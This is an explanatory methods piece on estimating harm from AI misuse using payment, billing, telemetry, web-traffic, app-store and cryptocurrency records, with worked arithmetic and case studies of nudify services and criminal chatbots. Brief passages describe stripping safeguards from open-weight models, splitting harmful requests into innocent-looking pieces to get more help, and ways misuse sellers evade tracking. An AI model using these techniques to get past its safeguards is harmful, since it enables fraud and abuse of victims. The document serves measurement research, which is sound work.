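# Using payment and usage records to measure the misuse of AI models

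## Choosing what to measure and finding the records

Misuse of AI means deliberately using an AI tool to harm other people or break the law. Examples include a swindler who has a chatbot write love letters to strangers and a teenager who pays a website to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude. The term excludes accidents and model failures during honest use. Many people who misuse these tools pay for them, and many who pay nothing still leave traces on a company's servers. Card payments, subscriptions, bills and usage logs may therefore provide evidence of how much harm the tools cause.

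The quantity to estimate is attributable harm, meaning harm that would not have happened without the AI tool. This is smaller than the total harm involving AI, because a scammer who used AI to write letters might otherwise have written them without it or copied them from another scammer.

Researchers cannot currently detect the effect of AI misuse in crime totals. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a review of 27 earlier estimates, puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised the cost by a fifth, that would add $100 billion a year, but the review concludes that the data are too incomplete and ambiguous for anyone to detect such an increase directly. The effect therefore has to be estimated from the bottom up, starting with records of the people who use the tools.

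### From a payment to a harm

A bank can confirm that somebody paid $20 for a month of a chatbot, but whether the payment led to any harm depends on five further things. The payer, or whoever has the password, has to use the chatbot. Some of that use has to be misuse, such as writing messages for a romance scam, in which a swindler feigns love to get money. One of the messages has to reach a person who believes it and pays, which is a harmful event. That person has to lose something as a result. And some of the loss has to be due to the chatbot, meaning that without it the swindler would have failed, found fewer victims, or taken less.

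Evidence for one of these steps is rarely evidence for the next. A bank record establishes only the payment, and server logs establish use. Misuse is harder to establish. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that a company often cannot tell whether a single piece of text is malicious without knowing where it goes and whom it affects. Victims and their banks know about the fraud and the loss, but they seldom know which tool the swindler used. No record shows how much of the loss was due to AI, because that depends on a comparison with what would have happened without it.

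Goldstein and Sastry ask separately whether a system can do a harmful task at all, how well it does the task compared with the alternatives, and whether people actually use it that way. They describe a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, but it did not compare the chatbot with a search engine, and the results of follow-up studies that did measure the difference were less clear-cut. Payment and usage records can help show whether people use a tool for harm, but not how much better it is than what offenders had before.

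A figure that mixes the steps is hard to interpret. The incident index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 study of insurance for AI, combines realized harms, thwarted misuse, company bans and lawsuits into one number. A banned account is evidence of misuse, but its owner may not have harmed anyone, and a lawsuit alleges a loss, perhaps years after the event. The study finds, from three annual data points, that usage is rising substantially faster than the index, but it describes the index as a very noisy signal that does not separate near misses from actual harms.

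### Income, takings, loss and harm without a price

Money changes hands at several points in a fraud, and the amounts can differ greatly. Suppose the swindler with the $20 subscription persuades one person to send $5,000. The people who move the money for him keep $1,000, and the victim spends another $300 on bank charges and a new phone number. The seller earns $20 from the misuse. The criminal takes in $5,000, or $4,000 after his helpers' cut, and the victim loses $5,300. All of these figures are correct, and someone could report any of them as "the cost of AI fraud".

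The ratio between what criminals earn and what their crimes cost others is not fixed. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, separated the direct costs of a crime from its indirect costs and the cost of defending against it, partly because sceptics suspected earlier studies of hype. Michael Levi, a criminologist and one of the co-authors, reports that indirect and defence costs may roughly equal what the criminals earn for older crimes that have moved online, but may be about ten times as large for new, purely digital crimes. An analyst who measured only criminals' earnings would therefore come reasonably close to the full cost in some cases and miss most of it in others. GovAI's $500 billion total consists of about $200 billion of direct losses to individuals, $200 billion of losses and response costs to businesses, and $100 billion of additional spending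 on defence. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damage to reputations and wider social harm.

Some harm can't be measured in money. When a customer buys a fake nude from a nudify service (a site, app or bot that makes such images from photographs of clothed people), the person in the picture may lose no money. The harm is humiliation, or fear of who has seen the image, and the seller's income measures neither. For this kind of harm, it is better to count the people affected than to invent a dollar value for each of them.

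It therefore helps to settle the question before looking for data. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template: among a given group with a given exposure, how many countable harms occur in a given period? "How much AI fraud is there?" might become "Among adults in Britain whom a stranger approached online for romance, how many sent money in 2026?" The answer to the second question is a number of people, and the wording makes it clear that measuring losses and the role of AI would take further work.

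### The formula

For harm that does have a price, the steps turn into a multiplication:

> attributable harm = paying users × share who misuse × harmful events per misuser × loss per event × share that would not have happened without AI

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 paying users and 0.1% of them, or 1,000 users, misuse it. If each misuser causes two harmful events a year, at a loss of $500 per event, the loss in which AI played some part is $1 million a year. If 30% of that loss would not have happened without the service, the harm attributable to the service is $300,000 a year.

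The published formula most similar to this one comes from computer security. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It does this for nine kinds of attack, once with little or no AI and once with AI, and the difference is the harm AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies it to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both also start from a baseline of little or no AI.

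Murray and colleagues based many of their numbers on judgment. Nine security experts estimated values for one kind of attack in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and the researchers used language models simulating experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities of success. This is mildly encouraging for anyone with access to usage records, which might supply the numbers of people and attempts. The modeling indicated that AI added risk in seven of the nine cases, but the researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

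Two of the factors are easy to miscalculate. Studies usually report the effect of AI as an increase over the baseline, but the formula uses a share of the total. If AI raises the number of successful scams from 100 to 130, the increase is 30%, but the share that would not have happened without AI is 30 out of 130, or 23%. If AI doubles the number, the share is 50%.

Loss per event has to be averaged over events, not offenders. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 offenders cause one event each, with a loss of $100, while the other ten cause 100 events each, with a loss of $10,000 per event. The true loss is about $10.1 million. An analyst who asked each offender for a typical loss per event and averaged the answers would get $199. Multiplied by 1,990 events, that gives about $400,000, roughly 1/25 of the true loss. Where a few heavy offenders cause most of the damage, which is plausible for organised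 fraud, this mistake can distort the estimate more than anything else in the calculation.

### How uncertain the product is

Suppose the analyst knows each of the five factors only to within a factor of 3 either way, so that a best guess of 30 could stand for anything from 10 to 90. That would be good accuracy for most of the factors. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Independent errors combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares, so five equal errors make a combined error √5 times as large as one of them. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 3 to the power √5, or about 12, either way. If all five errors are in the same direction, the factor is 3 to the power 5, or 243.

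The best estimate for the invented service is $300,000. The range is about $26,000 to $3.5 million if the errors are independent, but the true figure could be as low as $1,200 or as high as $73 million if all the errors are in the same direction.

The analyst has to defend the assumption that errors at different steps of the estimate are independent. GovAI notes that security vendors have a commercial reason to publish high figures, and a source with that motive may overestimate at every step. Errors can also offset each other. An overly broad definition of misuse inflates the share of users who misuse, but it lowers the number of events per misuser because it includes many people who do little harm.

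Mengesha and colleagues treat uncertainty in much the same way. They give each quantity a best estimate and an "uncertainty factor", multiply and divide the estimate by that factor to get a 95% interval, and then draw thousands of random values to see how the errors combine. Their rule is to give no estimate when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold. They wrote the rule for single quantities, but a product of several quantities can exceed the same limit. If the product is uncertain by a factor of about 12 either way, its range is 136-fold from bottom to top. Five quantities whose individual uncertainties look tolerable are enough to produce a range that wide, even when their errors are independent.

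The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how far better payment data would reduce the uncertainty. A perfect count of paying users, with no other improvement, would leave four uncertain factors and reduce the total uncertainty from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9. When one factor is much more uncertain than the rest, it accounts for most of the total. If the analyst knows four factors to within a factor of 1.5 but the share due to AI only to within a factor of 10, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 11.5, and knowing the other four exactly would reduce that only to 10. Analysts therefore gain most by improving the most uncertain factor, which will seldom be the number of payers.

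### Who holds the records

| Record | Holder | Contents | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and bank payments | Banks, card networks, payment processors | Payer, merchant name, category code, amount, date | Published summaries; anonymised data from specialist firms |
| App-store purchases | Apple, Google and other stores | Store account, app, price | Very little beyond outside estimates |
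| Cryptocurrency transfers | A public ledger | Amount, time, sending and receiving addresses | The transfers themselves, without names |
| Billing records | AI companies | Account, plan, means of payment, charges | Totals in announcements and securities filings |
| Telemetry | AI companies | Prompts, accounts, automatic flags | Statistics and case reports that the companies choose to publish |

Bank records give the broadest picture of who pays for AI services but show almost nothing about why. For *Not quite mAInstream* (2026), the Bank of America Institute searched card and bank transfers for the names of known AI merchants. It found that about 3% of the bank's households paid for AI services, a median of $20 a month. About 60% of the paying households spent $20 or less, and 7% spent more than $100. The card data cover only consumers with at least five transactions a month and exclude corporate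 cards, and the institute warns of some selection bias. The search also depends on the list of merchant names, so a dedicated misuse service, meaning one sold mainly for a harmful purpose, could escape it by billing under an unrelated company name.

Other holders of payment data have similar figures. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports PNC Bank's finding that about 2% of US households pay for generative AI. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) describes how the firm Indagari tracked subscriptions to a single chatbot using anonymised transactions from about 28 million US consumers. The payment company Stripe analysed AI spending among 250 million users of its digital wallet and found that the tenth of customers who spend most on AI raised their monthly spending from $183 to $359 between December 2025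 and March 2026. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about how many people pay and how much, but they can't tell from the payment whether a customer who spends $359 a month is a programmer, a small firm or a fraud gang.

When a subscriber pays inside a phone app, the card statement usually names Apple or Google, so the bank may not know which app the money was for, though the app store does. Anyone can read cryptocurrency transfers, but they identify the parties only by address, which is a string of characters. An investigator has to work out who controls the addresses before a transfer can link two identified parties.

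An AI company's billing system ties payments to accounts. Programs that use a model identify themselves with an API key, a secret code that charges the use to an account, so the company can track spending by key, but outsiders see only totals. According to the research firm Sacra, just over 11,900 customers of the AI company Anthropic brought in 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. The smaller customers spent an average of about $230 each that year. Spreading misuse evenly over revenue would assign about three-quarters of it to the large accounts, while spreading it evenly over customers would assign them almost none. The account holder is also not always the user. A reseller, lawful or not, buys access and passes it on to people the AI company cannot see.

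Telemetry, the record an AI company keeps of how people use its models, comes closest to showing misuse itself, but most public telemetry is general. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses combined data from its free and paid individual plans to describe who uses the chatbot and how often. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) uses similar data to report the share of requests on each topic, with practical advice now first at 28.1%. The topic of a request doesn't show what the user intends, since help with a letter counts as writing whether it is a job application or a ransom demand.

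A single well-chosen statistic can make a national estimate possible. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues combined that rate with user numbers, the American share of users and the proportion of poor replies from each model to estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations about self-harm tripled over the same period, so the rate of bad replies fell. These replies are model failures rather than misuse, but an estimate of misuse would need the same method. When the researchers tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend at all, because attackers do not identify themselves and nobody reports failed attacks.

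Companies could in principle publish similar rates for misuse, but the rates would be only as accurate as the detector, which misses some offenders and flags some innocent people. Goldstein and Sastry observed in 2024 that no third party verified whether AI companies catch particular misuses.

### Use that leaves no payment

Most people who use AI do not pay for it. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December 2026, cites Bloomberg for OpenAI's latest figures, which show that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and more than 100 million of them, about one in twelve, pay. The number of payers depends on who is counted. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* separately counted 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, so an analyst who compared the 50 million with the later 100 million might be comparing different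 groups.

American data have the same gap. In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 44% of US adults said they ever use ChatGPT, compared with the 3% of Bank of America households that pay for any AI service. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts adults and the other counts households, and some of the difference is paid use that the bank cannot identify. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*, which uses consumers' card data, cautions that its figures miss free plans, access through an employer and business spending.

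Free use of a company's chatbot still passes through the company's servers, but a model that runs on the user's own computer leaves neither a payment nor telemetry. Several developers publish their models' weights, the files of numbers that make a model work. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a model, remove its safeguards and use it in private. A user who rents a computer to do this pays the hosting firm, and the bill may not mention AI.

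Models with open weights and weakened or removed safeguards are the hardest to find in any company's records, but they may matter more than their share of users suggests. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes more than 20,000 tests of 14 text models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Only 5% to 7% of the responses looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and almost all of those came from models of this kind. The tests covered only text, and they measured what models will provide rather than what criminals choose.

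### Coverage, selection effects and confounds

Coverage is the share of the real activity that a source records. A supermarket's loyalty-card records, for example, leave out people who shop without a card. If the cards cover a quarter of sales, the manager can estimate a product's total sales by multiplying its card sales by four, provided that shoppers without cards buy much the same things.

That proviso is doubtful for AI payments. Suppose one user in twelve pays. If payers and non-payers are equally likely to misuse the tool, payment records cover about 8% of misusers. If payers are ten times as likely to misuse it, perhaps because serious offenders want higher usage limits, the records cover about 48%. Payers could also be less likely to misuse it, since a card payment leaves a name and a cautious offender may prefer a free account. To estimate the total number of misusers, we might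 therefore need to multiply the number who pay by 12, by about 2, or by well over 12, and we can't tell which from the payments alone.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases we see differ from those we don't. Online restaurant reviews, for example, come mostly from people who loved or hated the meal. The accounts that an AI company bans for misuse are also a selected group. AISI found that models gave more help when testers broke a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces than when they asked for it openly. Offenders who split up requests this way are presumably also harder to catch, so records of banned accounts will tend to overrepresent clumsy offenders, no matter how many accounts they include.

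A confound is a third factor that produces a correlation which people then mistake for cause and effect. For example, fires that draw more fire engines do more damage, because bigger fires both draw more engines and burn more of the building. Payment data can be misread in the same way. Suppose that criminal groups that spend more on AI also steal more money. AI may have made them more productive, but a large gang also buys more of everything else, including phones and stolen data, and would steal more than a small gang even if neither used AI.

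## Estimating the income of services sold for misuse

Dedicated misuse services are the easiest place to start, because most of their customers are paying for the misuse itself. Someone who buys credits on a nudify site probably wants to make a fake nude of a real person. A few customers will upload photographs of themselves or of a consenting partner, but these exceptions probably add little error compared with the other uncertainties. Measuring the services' income is harder, because they publish no accounts and analysts have to estimate it from outside.

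### From visits to income

Analysts usually estimate the income of these services from web traffic. They first list the sites, typically by searching for terms such as "undress AI" and following links from one site to another. A web-analytics firm such as SimilarWeb then estimates each site's traffic, including how many visits continue to a payment page. The analysts assume that some share of those visits end in a purchase, and multiply the number of purchases by a typical price.

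Suppose a hypothetical site gets a million visits a month, and 30,000 of them continue to a payment page. If 20% of those end in a purchase averaging $10, the site takes in $60,000 a month. If 70% end in a purchase averaging $20, it takes in $420,000. Neither pair of assumptions is absurd, but the resulting estimates differ sevenfold for the same traffic.

In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis estimated the turnover of nudify websites for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. They believed theirs was the first such estimate. They reviewed 85 sites by hand, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. They estimated the income of 18 of these sites at between $2.6 million and $18.4 million over six months.

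News reports often gave the result as "up to $36 million a year", which comes from doubling the top of the range, $18.4 million, to get $36.8 million. Doubling the bottom gives $5.2 million. If a single figure is needed, the midpoint of the doubled range on a logarithmic scale is about $14 million, uncertain by a factor of 2.7 either way. The range reflects only the assumptions that the analyst varied, so an error in the traffic data would shift both ends together. The range also leaves out 67 of the 85 sites.

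Doubling a six-month figure assumes that the next six months were similar. Total traffic suggests they were. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the top sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Traffic to individual sites was much less steady. The main domain of Clothoff, one of the best-known nudify services, had 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. If Clothoff was one of the ten, the others combined must have lost visits. A sample of 18 sites chosen in one half of the year may therefore account for a different share of the market in the other half.

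### Counting sites and visitors

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 websites, which had more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. It also cites the network-analysis firm Graphika, which counted over 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in one month of 2023. Together with the 18.5 million visitors in 2025, these figures might suggest that the market shrank by a quarter and then doubled.

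The three lists are too different to support that reading. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue included face-swap sites, image editors and clothes-changing tools if they let users make sexual images of real people. Its list therefore mixes dedicated misuse services with general-purpose services that lack safeguards, and some of the 40 million visitors presumably came for other purposes, such as putting their own face on a film star. One site accounted for 9 million of the 40 million. SimilarWeb had no traffic data for 21 of the sites, and the institute treats the firm's figures as rough indications of scale.

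Visitors are also different from visits. The ten most popular sites on the institute's list received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. That is more than the number of unique visitors to all 181 sites, so many people evidently came back. If 1% of visitors buy something, applying that rate to visits will overestimate sales. Adding up the unique visitors of separate sites causes a similar problem, because a person who tries three sites is counted three times.

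Cloned sites can distort the count in either direction. Among the 28 sites it examined closely, the institute found at least 12 clusters of domains that appeared to share an operator, partly by matching the small icons that browsers display for each site. Patane's 2026 study for Graphika, *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, describes 20 Facebook pages that advertised ten domains with slightly different spellings, all leading to identical-looking websites. When an advertised domain redirects people to the main service, one visit can appear in the traffic of both. But if an operator moves to a new domain after a takedown, an analyst with an old list of domains will think the customers have left. Some domains also show a harmless page to search engines and other automated visitors, so an automated search may miss them.

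Automated traffic is another source of error. Patane found about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated or fake, that posted more than 74,000 advertisements for one nudify service in eleven months. The ten busiest accounts attracted almost no response, so the number of posts indicates how much a seller advertises rather than how many customers it has. Programs that open web pages can also inflate visitor counts directly. Few of them are likely to reach a payment page, which is a good reason to start the calculation with visits to that page rather than to the front page.

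### What happens at the payment page

A site's payment page may not show how the seller is paid. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue detected the names or code of mainstream payment companies on many of the 181 sites, including Square on 39 and PayPal on 20, and found Visa branding on 19. It did not check whether the sites could take payments through these companies. When its researchers followed the payment process on the smaller group of 28 sites, they found that card options ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so the seller receives cryptocurrency even though the customer sees a familiar card form.

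Payment through intermediaries makes sales harder for an outsider to count from either bank data or web-traffic data. Bank data may record the purchase under the name of a crypto company, so a search for the names of nudify sites will miss it. Web-traffic data may show a visitor leaving for an intermediary that also serves lawful businesses, and the analyst has to recognise that intermediary as a checkout. Some sites display cryptocurrency addresses, which investigators can try to trace, but several payment processors create a new address for each transaction.

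Other payments may never pass through a web checkout. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store and spend inside the messaging app. Many nudify bots on Telegram take only Stars or other in-app payments. One large website used human "dealers", who accepted money through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App and forwarded it to the site. The site advertised that dealers could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month. An estimate that counts only visits to card and crypto checkouts will miss all of this income.

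Sellers also do not keep everything that customers pay. Many nudify services pay commissions to affiliates, outsiders who bring in customers through tracked links. One website claims to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million, at up to 40% of the revenue they brought in. If true, this implies at least $6.5 million in referred sales, since a lower average rate would mean more sales. Spread over two years, that would be at least $3.25 million a year from referrals to this one service, more than half of the low estimate for all 18 sites in the 2025 study. But the seller has a reason to exaggerate when recruiting affiliates, and Patane, who came across what appears to be the same claim, could not verify it.

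### From income to images

Dividing income by the price of an image gives a rough number of images, but the price is uncertain. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue says images cost as little as $1, and elsewhere gives a typical price of $0.10 to $0.50 per generation when customers buy credits. An income of $5.2 million a year would pay for 5.2 million images at $1 each, while an income of $36.8 million would pay for 368 million at $0.10 each. The higher figure is about 70 times the lower, close to the hundredfold limit beyond which Mengesha and colleagues would give no estimate.

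Even that range depends on several more assumptions:

- All the income comes from still images. Many services also sell videos, which may cost more.
- Customers use all the credits they buy. Some credits probably go to waste, as many gym memberships do.
- Each image has a price. Some sites offer unlimited use for about $200 a year, so a subscriber's thousandth image costs nothing extra.
- The seller delivers. A site that takes the money and returns nothing has income but makes no images.
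- Each image shows a real person who did not consent.

The calculation also leaves out free images. Most of the services give new users between one and five images before charging them. If one in ten of the 18.5 million monthly visitors in the 2025 study made a single free image, that would be about 22 million images a year, or four times the lowest estimate of paid images. A site that raised its free allowance to attract users could lose income while causing more harm.

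The number of people harmed is harder still to infer from income, because a customer who spends $10 on thirty fake images may be buying thirty versions of the same photograph or one picture of each of thirty classmates. Surveys that ask people whether somebody has made such an image of them are a more direct way to count victims.

### Income from app stores

Estimates of app-store income don't require guessing how many visitors buy, but they make it harder to tell what customers bought. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, published in April 2026, reports that the nudify apps its researchers found had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue. Both figures come from AppMagic, a firm that estimates app sales. That is about 25 cents per download, so most people who installed the apps presumably paid nothing.

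This $122 million is not comparable to the $36 million for websites because it is a "lifetime" figure, which covers all the years an app has been on sale, including any before it gained the feature that put it on the list.

The researchers typed seven terms into each app store, including "nudify", "undress" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each term with AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist. A face-swap app met their criteria if it would put a clothed woman's face on a naked body. Of the 95 apps they found, 18 on Apple's store and 20 on Google's met the criteria.

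This kind of test shows what an app can do but doesn't measure how customers use it. Several of the apps sell ordinary entertainment to large audiences. The maker of one, AI Face Swap, said it had been unaware of the problem and had added safeguards. Another, Reface, offered no free features, so the researchers did not test it, though they noted templates showing bikinis and *Playboy* covers. Reface's lawyer replied that the templates contained no nudity and that Google had found the app fully compliant with its rules. At the other extreme, Magic AI had a template, available only to paying subscribers, for removing clothes from a photograph of a real person.

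Nobody has published the share of the $122 million that came from making fake nudes. A 5% share would be about $6 million, and a 50% share about $61 million. Someone with AppMagic's figures for each app could make a low estimate by adding up the income of the apps whose paid features are mainly sexual, leaving out those that mainly sell face swaps and photo filters. The full $122 million is an upper limit for the listed apps only if AppMagic's figures are accurate and customers paid through the app stores.

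The project's earlier figures show how much the total depends on which apps are listed. In January 2026 its researchers had found 55 such apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's, according to the Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). 9to5Mac reported that the apps on that list had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. The April total was 222 million lower for downloads and $5 million higher for revenue. Lifetime downloads of the same apps cannot fall, so the two lists must have differed. The January investigation looked for nudify apps in general, while the April one followed particular searches, and the stores had removed dozens of apps between the two investigations.

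### Chatbots for criminals

Sales of chatbots made for criminals looked small when researchers first measured them. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a study of 212 criminal services built on language models, put one seller's income at about $28,000 over two months. At that rate, the seller would make $168,000 a year, about a thirtieth of the low estimate for the 18 nudify sites. The study covers 2023, the market's first year, and its figure is now mainly of historical interest.

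Misuse can be common even when sales are low, because offenders can get much the same thing for free. A later study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified more than 11,000 uncensored models, meaning downloadable models without the usual safeguards. Some had over a million downloads. The study found such models in hundreds of malicious applications, and found forum users sharing scripts for building cheap substitutes for the commercial criminal chatbots. If offenders switch from buying a chatbot to building one, sellers' income falls while misuse stays the same or grows. Download counts can't replace sales figures as a measure of misuse, because one person may download a model many times and many people download models out of curiosity or for research.

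Fraud by sellers is also a bigger worry in this market than in most, because a buyer who pays for an illegal chatbot and receives nothing, or an ordinary chatbot under a new name, can hardly complain to the police. Payments to a seller therefore prove that people wanted a criminal chatbot, but not that they got one. Repeat purchases would be better evidence that they did, because few people pay twice for a product that does not work.

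### A check against real sales records

Outside estimates of illicit income can rarely be tested, but researchers who studied email spam had a chance to test some. In the late 2000s, much spam advertised online pharmacies that sold drugs without a prescription. Estimates of the money involved ranged from a few million dollars a year for all Russian spammers to $2 million a day for a single network of hijacked computers.

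In *Show Me the Money* (2011), Kanich, Weaver and colleagues counted orders without seeing the sellers' books. Many of the shops numbered their orders in sequence. If a researcher's order is number 10,000 and another a week later is number 12,100, the shop has had about 2,100 orders that week, or 300 a day. To check that the numbers counted orders, the researchers placed pairs of orders a few seconds apart. The numbers were almost always consecutive, except at one business that used only odd numbers. By this count, seven pharmacy businesses together received more than 82,000 orders a month.

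The researchers had to guess the average price. They tried three values: $100, from an earlier study with only 28 customers; the price of the cheapest popular item in each shop; and an average of the lowest prices, weighted by how often customers chose each drug. For GlavMed, one of the largest businesses, the estimated income was $1.8 million a month using $100 and $1 million using the weighted average of $57.

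Rival online pharmacy owners hacked one another and leaked the stolen sales records. In *PharmaLeaks* (2012), McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed these records for three businesses, covering more than $185 million in sales. For GlavMed and its sister business SpamIt, the true number of orders was 8% to 35% lower than the order numbers implied, because some customers abandoned their purchases and banks declined others. But the average completed order was $115 for GlavMed and $135 for SpamIt, more than the $100 assumed in estimates of their income. These two errors nearly cancelled, so the estimates came within 6% of GlavMed's true income and 13% of SpamIt's.

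This good result was partly luck. The more careful price estimate, $57 per order, would have put GlavMed's income at least a third too low. The price estimate for the third business, Rx-Promotion, was probably also too low. Its payment processor's leaked accounts showed $609,000 in 27 days, or $58 per order on Kanich and colleagues' count, almost exactly their weighted estimate of $57. They suspected that both numbers were wrong, and the sales records later put the average at about $170 for American customers over the whole of 2010. That average includes expensive opioids, which the business was struggling to process payments for during those 27 days, so the figures are not directly comparable.

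The leaked records also suggest that the shops generally sent customers a product. Repeat orders made up 27% of GlavMed's revenue and 38% of SpamIt's, which would be unlikely if the shops kept the money and sent nothing. The researchers had placed several hundred orders themselves and almost always received a product.

However, the records supported only the method of counting orders. The estimates for nudify sites start from traffic and rely on a guess about how many visitors buy, and the spam research gives less reason to trust that step. Kanich and colleagues found that 0.5% of visitors to one pharmacy business put something in their shopping basket, compared with 2% in their earlier study of a similar shop, and some of those visitors may not have gone on to buy. The basket rate was 0.72% for American visitors and 0.09% for visitors from the Philippines, so a site's income depends heavily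 on where its traffic comes from.

Estimates for the whole market disagreed just as badly. McCoy and colleagues contrast an estimate of about 86,000 orders a month, from the order-number method, with one of more than 640,000, from a study that used search traffic. The two estimates did not cover exactly the same shops, but the records show that GlavMed and SpamIt together completed only about 38,000 orders a month, which fits the lower estimate much better.

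Nobody appears to have tried the order-number method on nudify services, and doing so raises an ethical problem because it requires purchases. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue decided against paying the operators or uploading any pictures, since even an image of an object might help train the models. But the pharmacies usually issued an order number before the bank approved the payment, and if nudify sites do the same, an investigator could perhaps get order numbers without completing a purchase. A seller who learned of the method could defeat it by numbering orders at random.

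No nudify firm's sales records appear to be public either. The closest substitute is a whistleblower's account of Clothoff. According to *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*, a news report on an investigation by *Der Spiegel*, the service runs on a budget of about $3.5 million a year. If sales cover that spending, Clothoff must take in at least that much, which is two-thirds of the low annual estimate for all 18 sites in the 2025 study. Either Clothoff dominates the market, or it earns a lot outside its website, for example through Telegram bots, or the low estimate is too low.

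Records of actual income are available for a much smaller service, the nudify app Crushmate. Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) describes documents that a Chinese company filed to support a US trademark application for the app. They suggest that it earned more than $45,000 in subscriptions between December 2023 and July 2024, or about $6,000 a month. The figure comes from the company itself and covers one app, so it cannot validate an estimate for the whole industry. But Crushmate was on Apple's store, so an analyst could ask a firm such as AppMagic for its estimate of the app's income in the same months and compare it with the company's figure.

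## Tracing cryptocurrency payments to scams

In a fraud, the victims' payments usually matter more than the scammer's spending on tools. Payments in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin appear on a public ledger, but under addresses instead of names. One person can create thousands of addresses for free, so to estimate how much scammers take in, an analyst has to work out which addresses belong to them.

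### From an address to a name

Tracing starts with a "seed", an address already tied to a crime. A victim may report the address they paid, or an investigator may copy one from a scam website or make a small test purchase. Tracing firms also collect names from court documents, data leaks and exchanges, which are businesses where people buy, sell and store cryptocurrency.

The analyst then looks for other addresses with the same owner. The most widely used method, the joint-payment rule, applies to Bitcoin, where one transfer can draw on several addresses and the sender needs a secret key for each. If addresses A and B pay together, the rule assigns them to one owner. If B and C later pay together, C joins the group. Analysts also try to identify change. As with a banknote, a Bitcoin payer hands over the whole amount and gets the remainder back, often at a new address. Firms also look for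 patterns specific to one service, such as the way it moves customers' deposits.

A name attached to one address then applies to the whole group. *GraphSense* (2021), which describes a tracing platform, explains that naming one address of a large service can identify hundreds of thousands of others. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) used the joint-payment rule to find 69 groups, with 1,563 addresses, linked to fake trading platforms. Burns Koven (2026), testifying to the US Senate for the tracing firm Chainalysis, said that one payment to a scam can often reveal hundreds of other victims' payments. *Extracting and Verifying Illicit Bitcoin Addresses from Underground Forum Discussions* (2026) warns that grouping can also spread a wrong label to addresses that nobody has checked.

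### A small ledger

Suppose a scammer cheats Ann, Ben and Cal out of $8,500 in total. Ignoring fees, the ledger shows these transfers, although it gives only addresses and not the names:

| Step | Sender | Receiver | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | A | $1,000 |
| 2 | Ben | B | $2,000 |
| 3 | A and B together | D | $3,000 |
| 4 | Ann | A | $500 |
| 5 | A and D together | A money changer | $3,500 |
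| 6 | Cal | C | $5,000 |
| 7 | An honest trader | T | $40,000 |
| 8 | C and T together | An exchange's main store | $45,000 |

The scammer holds the keys to A, B and D. C is the scammer's account at an exchange, and T is the honest trader's account at the same exchange. The exchange holds the keys to C and T and sweeps their deposits together in step 8.

Ann reports address A, which received $1,500. Steps 3 and 5 connect A with B and D, and together the three addresses received $6,500. But $3,000 of that is Ann's and Ben's money moving from A and B to D, so the analyst has counted it twice. Leaving out transfers within the group gives $3,500, which is the correct total for Ann and Ben but omits Cal's payment. The uncorrected $6,500 is closer to the true total only because the double counting offsets part of Cal's missing payment.

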